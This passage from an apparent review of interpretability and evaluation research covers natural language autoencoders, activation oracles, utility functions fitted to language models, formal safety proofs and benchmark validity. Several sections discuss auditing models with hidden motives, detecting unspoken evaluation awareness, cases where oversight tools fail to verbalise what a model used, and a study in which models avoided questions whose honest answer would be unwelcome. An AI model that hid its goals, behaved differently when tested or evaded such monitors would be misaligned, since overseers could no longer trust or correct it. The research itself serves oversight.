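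According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new tool and without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 percent with other tools. The tool mainly helped connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of them that the auditor found.

The explanations depended heavily on the choice of layer. Those from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the biases of reward models, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned particular biases. An auditor who tried only the later layer would probably have missed the motive.

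In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that a natural language autoencoder still works on lightly retrained versions of its target model. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also added and subtracted activations, as in the well-known word analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The explanations mostly named the word that completed the analogy and seldom the subtracted word.

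### Confabulated details

Confabulation, the production of fluent, confident details that are false, is common in these explanations. In the couplet experiment, the verbaliser quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations from the Opus 4.6 version into claims and check them against the input text. It judged 64 percent of claims about themes to be supported, but only 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

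When the researchers deleted claims from the explanations one at a time, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one. The rate of false claims still stayed roughly flat with further training, although this difference might have been expected to lower it.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) got a worse result with open models. They examined the four versions that Anthropic had released and found that the input text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of claims. When they trained three versions of their own, false claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. Even so, another language model, given only an explanation, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Explanations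 can thus be very informative as a whole even when most of their individual claims are wrong. The rate of unsupported claims may slightly exaggerate the problem, since a correct claim about what the model expects next could count as unsupported by the text so far.

One example suggests how false details can carry information. The input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the verbaliser produced "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but their surnames resemble the real one and might help the reconstructor almost as much.

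Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested explanations for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, by replacing specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 percent of the claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that the activation contained. In artificial tasks where every fact was known, the two models developed private codes in all five standard runs, with the reconstructor relying on false wording that meant nothing to a separately trained reconstructor.

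Lek and colleagues changed the reward in Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. This helps because the ordinary loss can fail to reward useful information. For example, if an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the explanation "horizontal" rules out two directions. But the remaining two are opposites and average to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation. A noisy copy that points roughly up and to the right makes "horizontal" useful, because together they indicate "right". Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of confabulation, but its reward still does not measure whether the text is true.

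### The Carthage experiments

Training starts from Claude's guesses, so they could introduce ideas unrelated to the target into the explanations. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the guesses and keeping the rest of the procedure almost the same.

First they ended every guess with the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbaliser added this sentence to every explanation. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about 12 percent of the training. This was probably because explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes uses up space without helping the reconstructor.

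Next they had Claude work a love of Carthage into its descriptions, for example by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. This was also easy to remove, with only 9 percent of explanations mentioning Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. By the end, 2 out of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, neither admiringly. The method is therefore somewhat robust to irrelevant ideas in the warm start.

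It was much less robust to false statements. In the third experiment, the researchers told Claude to write untrue statements related to the text. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then compared the resulting version with one that started from ordinary guesses.

| | Normal start | False start |
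|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means that Claude judged the claim true of the input text. The version with the false start ended with 99.3 percent implausible claims but almost the same reconstruction score as the normal version, so no one could have told from the scores alone which version's claims were more truthful. The normal version's claims also became less plausible during training.

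A few true statements may have been enough for reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes how the text ends, explained 67 percent of the variance. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to use.

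The researchers used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's setup for the same model. Even their normal version was far less accurate than Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6, so the proportion of false claims may not carry over to larger models. The main result does not depend on that proportion, because one example is enough to show that almost entirely false text can have a good reconstruction score.

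### When the verbaliser draws on its own knowledge

An explanation can be true but still mislead people about where its information came from. A verbaliser is a language model, so it may work out the input text from the activation and then add its own knowledge or inferences. For example, if a verbaliser is given an activation from a sentence about Paris and writes that Paris is in France, the target model may have represented that fact, or the verbaliser may have added it.

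The problem also affects activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic describes using one to extract a secret word from a model that had learned to give hints about the word without stating it. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" gets relevant information faster than an open-ended description, but it also suggests an answer.

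In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a similar question-answering verbaliser on simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. It averaged 64 percent with activations from a Llama model. The ordinary Llama model also averaged 64 percent when given only the input text and the question. Success on such questions therefore does not show that the verbaliser has read anything from the target model beyond the input text.

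Li and colleagues then trained target models on facts about invented people, which the verbaliser had not been trained on. When the facts matched what a person's name suggested, the verbaliser identified the country of origin 72 percent of the time. This fell to 3 percent when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used invented countries. They also trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the facts, and the verbaliser still named people's favourite foods correctly 45 percent of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were at most ten foods to choose from.

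These experiments used older methods and models with about 8 billion parameters. A natural language autoencoder starts from copies of its target, so its knowledge is less likely to differ from the target's, but it is harder to tell where a correct statement came from. In Anthropic's audit, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had already learned about the biases from the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training drew out knowledge the target had. That knowledge is useful to an auditor wherever it came from, but its appearance in an explanation does not prove that the target was using it at that moment.

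*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and invented details when pressed to be specific. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that some poor results came from how the answers were scored. On one task, an oracle was right only half the time because it usually answered "No", but how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" still separated positive from negative cases fairly well. They also reduced vagueness and invented details by changing several parts of the training together, including the questions, the layers the oracle reads and the strength of the inserted activations.

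*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle normally gives no sign of how certain it is. One remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly and keep only the answers on which most attempts agree. In the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent by requiring agreement in at least eight of ten attempts, but this left answers for only 19 percent of cases. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses, but would not filter out an error that the oracle makes every time because of its assumptions.

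Denamganaï tested whether natural language autoencoders reveal if a hint in the prompt caused the target's answer, which the transcript does not show. Denamganaï checked the hint's effect by running the target again without it. A simple linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint, and a language model that read them recovered little of the information. An activation oracle and the logit lens did no better. This is worrying for oversight, because the activation contained the information and none of the three tools put it into words. The test covered two open models with up to 12 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well versions for much larger models would do.

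### Checking the readings of evaluation awareness

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not express, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Researchers cannot observe the model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the autoencoders' explanations changed when the model's belief should have changed. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a language model grade the explanations for those tokens. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation referred to a test.

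- They compared tests with real use. The readings showed awareness on 26 percent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and on 16 percent of runs in a test for destructive coding, where the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic gives the rate for ordinary conversations as under 1 percent.
- They changed the model's activations along a direction taken from prompts that told it that it was in a test. Moving towards this direction raised the readings in all six tests they tried, and moving away lowered them.
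- They had Claude rewrite test questions as realistic requests, turning a chemistry question, for example, into a message from someone in a laboratory. The readings fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. This is a strong objection to the first and third checks, since real conversations and realistic rewrites differ from tests in those respects. It is weaker against the second, where the researchers changed activations, not the prompt's style. But the direction they used may have represented the topic of testing without any belief about the current situation, and the verbaliser could have reported that topic. Together, the checks make it likely that the readings track something related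 to tests, but do not establish that it is a belief.

The percentages also depend on the number of tokens. If each explanation had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 39 percent of transcripts with 50 explanations would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The low rate in real conversations shows that false alarms are much rarer than this, but the figures for tests would probably be higher with 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

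### Reading for themes

Anthropic advises people to read explanations for recurring themes and to confirm their findings by other methods. There is some support for focusing on recurring themes. Claims about themes were more accurate than claims about details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But about a third of the claims about themes were still unsupported, and these figures concern the input text, not the model's reasoning. The verbaliser can also cause repetition. After the warm start in the first Carthage experiment, every explanation mentioned the destruction of Carthage.

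Denamganaï found that a language model could usually match an explanation to the conversation it described. But when the model had to rank a true account of the conversation against rivals with one or two altered claims, it closed only 12 to 25 percent of the gap between uninformed and perfect ranking, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it had the transcript. Auditors often need more detail than a conversation's theme, for example to distinguish a model that is considering whether a user is lying from one that is planning to lie.

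Researchers therefore have to rely mainly on other methods to confirm an explanation. Šekrst and Geld argue that such confirmation is available mainly where people need it least, since hidden goals have no known answer to check against. The language-switching case shows that this is too pessimistic as a general rule, because a hidden cause can leave traces in training data. Researchers can also measure a tool's error rate on verifiable facts about processing, as Denamganaï did with the hints. But if a deceptive plan has left no such trace, they may have only the explanation, which then remains a hypothesis.

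The absence of a theme from the explanations is even weaker evidence. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the explanations for the tokens next to that remark gave no sign of this suspicion. The verbaliser also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so auditors can realistically examine only part of a long transcript and may miss the part that matters.

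## Mathematical models of an AI system's goals and proofs of its safety

An auditor who suspects a hidden goal can also study the system's choices instead of its activations. If the choices are consistent enough, a utility function can summarise them by giving every outcome a number, so that the system always picks the outcome with the higher number. Other researchers try to prove in advance that a system will stay within safe limits, whatever its goals. In both cases, we may learn little about the system even if the mathematics is correct, because the utility function may be one of many accounts that fit the same choices, and the proof may be about an idealised version of the system.

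### What a utility function says about a system's insides

A program that chooses between two prizes at a time might follow three stored rules: kayak over horse, horse over parrot, and kayak over parrot. If someone assigns 3 to the kayak, 2 to the horse and 1 to the parrot, the program always picks the prize with the higher number. The numbers 100, 2 and −5 would work equally well because only their order matters.

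For a finite set of outcomes, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if they rank any two outcomes or treat them as equal. They are transitive if *x* ranks above *z* whenever *x* ranks above *y* and *y* ranks above *z*. One such utility function assigns each outcome the number of outcomes ranked below it. If the program's last rule were "parrot over kayak", its preferences would form a cycle and no utility function could represent them.

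The theorem therefore rules out cycles, but it does not show that the program stores or compares any numbers. A different program could store 3, 2 and 1, compare them, and make the same choices. The two programs might behave differently if someone adds a fourth prize. The program that compares numbers needs only one more number, and its choices stay free of cycles, while the program with stored rules needs three more rules, which could easily create a cycle.

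A program's choices between gambles give more information about its utilities. If these choices meet some further conditions, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On one set of numbers, an even chance of the kayak or the parrot is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the horse. On the other set, it is worth 47.5, far more than the horse. Watching the program choose between the gamble and the horse would therefore distinguish the two sets. Enough choices of this kind would determine the utilities except for their zero point and unit, which are conventional, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but they would not show how the program reaches its choices.

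A system can avoid being exploited through cyclic preferences without ranking every outcome, so the risk of exploitation does not show that any capable system will end up with a utility function, as some people expect. For example, a system with cyclic preferences might pay a penny to swap a parrot for a horse, another to swap the horse for a kayak, and another to swap the kayak for the parrot. It would then have the parrot again but have lost three pennies. It could avoid this loss by refusing any trade that would complete the cycle. Chess programs also play at a superhuman level while considering only legal moves, so great skill does not require preferences about the world beyond the board.

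### One habit and three sets of goals

Suppose that a person who is offered tea or coffee always takes tea. At least three accounts of her goals fit this behaviour.

| Account | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the drink she values more |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the drink she values less |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | takes tea whatever its value |

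All three predict tea every time, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. But someone who wants to serve her well should bring tea if she is rational and coffee if she is anti-rational. A helper who can't tell which she is could toss a coin, which loses half a point on average in either case, and no other policy has a better worst case.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π, meaning what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if

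*p*(*R*) = π

They assumed that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, π, and showed that every possible reward function still fits π when paired with some planner. Each of the three accounts of the tea drinker has a counterpart for any agent. The observer can always assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and call the agent rational. The observer can also reverse both the reward and the planner, or say that the agent wants nothing and simply follows π.

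Armstrong and Mindermann found that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude these accounts, though they may seem contrived. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function.

1. Any pair that fits must contain the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. If the policy takes a million bits to write down, no fitting pair can be much shorter.
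2. A short program can turn the policy into the habit account, or into either of the other contrived ones. This might add a hundred bits, so these accounts are close to the shortest possible.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little. The account we intend therefore has an opposite of almost the same length.

Like other arguments from program length, this one depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, but it is hard to rebut. Simplicity can at best produce a tie between the intended pair and the habit account. The intended pair might be the most compact way to generate the person's behaviour, because "she likes tea" is often shorter than a list of everything she drinks, but the habit account can use the same compact program to generate the habit.

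Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the intended pair does worse than the alternatives rather than tying with them. A good account of a human must include how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, information that the behaviour alone does not contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people wanted would have to include the size of this bias for each product.

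### Replies that add assumptions about the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring goals from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as approximately rational or which rewards are likely. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests.

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which an agent chooses better options more often but makes random mistakes. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If the person takes tea nine times out of ten, tea must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than coffee. This assumption rules out the anti-rational account. But it also treats every frequent choice as a sign of what the agent values, which implies that someone who keeps failing to give up smoking wants to smoke.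 Owain Evans and colleagues instead allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. This works better when the model includes the biases the person has.

Researchers can look inside a neural network, which gives them evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. They might find that the network estimates the value of each option before it acts, which would count against the view that it acts out of habit. Internal evidence is less help in deciding whether the network maximizes a reward or minimizes a penalty, because both can involve the same arithmetic, and engineers switch between the two descriptions freely. The choice hardly matters for predicting what the network will do, but it matters when we study a human, because we want to know which outcome would be good for her.

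### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and required 23 models to say which of two they would prefer by answering "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, presented the options in both orders, and combined the answers into a probability.

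They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick *x* about 76 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted new choices better for larger models. Among the largest, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if a model answered each question at random. Mazeika and colleagues also found that linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika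 and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models.

Their best-known results are exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a given country, they fitted a curve to the utility of *N* units:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

They calculated from these curves that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

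These ratios are more fragile than the rankings behind them. If two goods have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their *b* values. Halving that difference reduces a rate of 10 to about 3.2 without changing which good ranks higher. In an informal rerun with GPT-4o, the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7 when each option also stated who would die, but the order of the countries stayed the same. The new wording may have changed the question, since the original prompt can be read as asking which of two pieces of news is better, while the longer one makes clear that saving one group means losing the other. But people took the exchange rates to describe that kind of trade.

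### Wording, order and a neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes affected the utilities. They translated the questions into seven languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted the questions into long software logs. The utilities from different versions of the questions correlated strongly.

Other researchers have found much less stability. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a rating scale. The model favoured some countries over others when the scale had four points and no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison when they added a fifth point in the middle. Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the forced choice. The result is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o openly prefers some lives, but less of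 a problem for the claim that it has hidden tendencies. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and developers have good reason to train it to do so.

The order of the options can also affect which outcome a model chooses, because some models answer "A" to certain questions whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which neither answer lets the model express directly. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities much better at predicting new choices. But averaging would also cancel a bias towards the letter "A", so the improvement does not show that the model is indifferent.

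In some settings, the order of the options or the wording of the question has a large effect on a model's answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. At horizons of one to five years, models from several families changed their answer more than half the time when the two options swapped places. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that rewording trolley problems moved the models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. It argues that no wording is neutral, so researchers can't use any one version to measure what the model really favours.

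### Tests beyond the original choices

A good fit to one set of choices is weak evidence of values unless it also predicts something else. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote weaker and stronger versions of statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, making a seven-step "ladder" from each. A model that prefers *A* to *B* should also prefer an improved *A* to *B*. They compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements and counted how often a model's preference for the ladder statement never fell as the statement improved. The average across 16 model configurations was 59.5 percent. When comparing two steps directly, the same models almost always picked the better one, so they recognised the improvement but did not apply it consistently.

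Each comparison in this test had 20 trials, and a single changed answer could make a whole ladder fail. Most failures were small dips in a rising curve. But a model whose preference never changes passes the test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 percent, although its average preference hardly rose from the weakest statements to the strongest.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that scores did not rise steadily with model size. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model scored higher than both the smaller and the larger one, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the scores of all three by 17 to 33 percentage points.

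In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Utilities they fitted to seven models' choices predicted new choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's work won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome near the top of that model's ranking or one near the bottom. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

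The models could have done better, because urging them to make an effort raised the win rate to 76.8 percent. They also responded to some consequences, as their work got worse when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. The null result therefore seems specific to the fitted utilities. A model might still act on such preferences when it chooses between actions, even if they do not affect how well it writes.

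*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) found better evidence of preferences by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. This is consistent with the result about ladders, because a model can rank a fixed set of options without cycles and still respond inconsistently when someone improves one of them.

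These preferences are closer to ordinary use than a choice between kayaks and asteroid impacts, and a developer might reasonably expect a model to avoid unwelcome truths in other settings too. But Wang and colleagues deliberately define a preference as a disposition to choose, so their results would be the same whether a model compares the options on a common scale or has learned many separate habits.

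### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

A proof avoids the problem that different models can fit the same data, and the theorem is established once a computer has checked every step. But the theorem's terms, such as "network", "input" and "safe", may not match the system that people use.

Network verification is a clear example. Researchers choose an input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and try to prove that no small change to it will alter the network's answer. Suppose the network gives the right answer whenever this quantity is positive:

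*m* = 2*f*(*x*) − *f*(1 − *x*)

As before, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. If *x* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, then *f*(*x*) is at least 0.4 and *f*(1 − *x*) is at most 0.6. The margin *m* is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the answer is right for every *x* in the range, including values nobody has tested. Verifiers compute such bounds for much larger networks and return "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. Wu and colleagues used similar bounds in their proofs about permutation networks.

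This calculation uses exact numbers, but computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the rest. The result can then depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in double precision, a common format. With rounding downwards, the computer works out

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If it subtracts first, it gets (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1, which is correct.

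A deployed network adds up long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on the hardware and software. The theorem about exact arithmetic is true, but the deployed program computes a slightly different function, which may also vary between machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that verifiers that bound the exact network therefore bound the wrong function.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, and an error of one millionth would not invalidate a guarantee with a margin of 0.2. They matter when the proven margin is about as small as the error. Such cases are rare, but a guarantee is meant to cover rare cases. A verifier can account for rounding by proving that the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error for every order of operations the deployed system might use. This requires a description of the hardware and software as well as the weights.

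### Guaranteed safe AI

Floating-point arithmetic at least follows published rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes proofs about something much harder to describe, the effects of an AI system on the world. It combines three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
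- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model says.

The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million. The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it does not have to cover everything else, and it should be conservative where the details are uncertain.

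In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove limits on what an AI will do, and that no intelligence, however great, can do what is provably impossible. They imagined drones and DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety.

An obvious objection to proofs of an AI system's safety is that no machine in use has one. Engineers used formal methods on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, and could rule out certain errors in the computer's design. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, because their proofs did not cover dust, a faulty transistor or a mistaken estimate of the terrain. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none of them can prove that a car will never crash, because the car has only an approximate and uncertain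 picture of the road.

Proofs about biology are harder still, because proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless might require predicting its effect on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares asking for such a proof to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The talk supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

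Defenders of the approach can reply that a cautious world model does not need to simulate a body. A synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list, and engineers could probably prove that its software obeys this rule. That guarantee would be useful, but biologists would still have to do the difficult work of deciding, by ordinary methods, which sequences belong on the list, and the machine could not make anything new. Other specifications raise a similar difficulty. A proof that a chatbot never lies requires a mathematical definition of lying, and a chatbot could satisfy a poor definition while misleading its users.

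A simple calculation shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most ε as long as the model covers what actually happens, and the chance that it does not is δ. Then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1 percent, the total is about 1 percent. Making ε a thousand times smaller would hardly change it. δ is an estimate based on experience and judgement, and no proof inside the model can supply it.

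Supporters also reply that past experience is a poor guide, because AI will make mathematics much easier and because people will need stronger defences against more capable adversaries. The prediction about mathematics has come true. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, so producing a proof is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Easier proofs should make verified software far more common, but they help less with drones and viruses, where the main difficulty is finding a trustworthy world model and specification. The need for stronger defences is a good reason to attempt safety proofs in these areas, but it isn't evidence that the attempt will succeed.

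### Proofs that safety is impossible

People can also read too much into an impossibility proof. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, objects to press summaries that took the argument to mean that safe complex AI is impossible and formal verification is pointless.

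The argument builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. No single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program does something harmful only after another program stops, then a procedure that could always detect harm could also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

The theorem covers all possible programs, including ones designed to be impossible to analyse. It does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, just as the halting problem does not rule out showing that a program which prints one word and ends will stop. Engineers can respond by building only systems they can verify, although this may mean giving up some capability.

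## Whether evaluations measure the property they name

A proof that a chatbot never lies is only as good as its definition of lying, and the same is true of benchmarks for honesty, reasoning or bias. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. If a reasoning benchmark has low construct validity, a high score may be weak evidence that a model reasons well, even if the answer key is perfect.

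### From a property to a score

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers must measure abstract, contested concepts, as social scientists have tried to do for over fifty years with concepts like democracy and ideology. They recommend distinguishing four things: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition that names observable signs of it, the instruments that detect those signs, and the resulting measurements.

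One of Wallach and colleagues' examples is text that demeans social groups. A definition might count certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals. Someone with a disability could object that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Better software for counting the patterns would not settle this dispute, because it is about the definition. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the measuring instruments, which makes it hard to tell what they have measured.

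Researchers make several more choices between the definition and the published score, and each has reasonable alternatives.

- Items: a benchmark contains a small sample of the questions that could test the property. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.
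- Prompt and software: Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared their rankings of three models with those from an earlier project. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where a model's free-form answer had to match the key exactly. The likely reason is that the earlier project had included worked examples in its prompts.
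- Scoring rule: Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, counted refusals and unfinished answers as failures. If they had counted them as correct, Claude Fable 5.2 would have risen from 73.7 to 76.9 percent and overtaken GPT-6.1 Terra, at 76.4.
- Aggregation: researchers have to combine many results into one number, and the method can change which model comes first.
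- Name: somebody decides to call the number "reasoning" or "bias".

Two imaginary models answering ten questions illustrate the effect of aggregation. Model A has a 90 percent chance of answering any question correctly on each try. Model B always gets the same eight questions right and the other two wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one try | 90% | 80% |
| Average chance of four successes in a row | 66% | 80% |

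Both rows fairly summarise the same behaviour. A is the better choice for someone who can check answers and try again, because it will eventually solve all ten questions, while B is better for running unattended on the eight questions it can answer.

The ranking of real models can also change with the measure used. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on single tries (96.1 to 95.6 percent) but lower on repeated success (79.1 to 80.5 percent). Both gaps are smaller than the margins of error, so neither ranking is secure.

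### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often researchers justify these choices. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these papers, and 29 experts then chose and reviewed 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

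| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Chose items only because they were readily available | 12.3% |

Among the papers that gave a definition, 47.8 percent defined a property whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

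These figures describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be good even if the paper that introduced it left out a statistical test. The reviewers had to use judgement, and on 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

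Bean and colleagues present a case study of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that has been one of the most widely used tests of mathematical reasoning. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, though models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the originals have leaked into training data. They are more doubtful that the score measures logical reasoning in general.

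### Benchmarks that share a name

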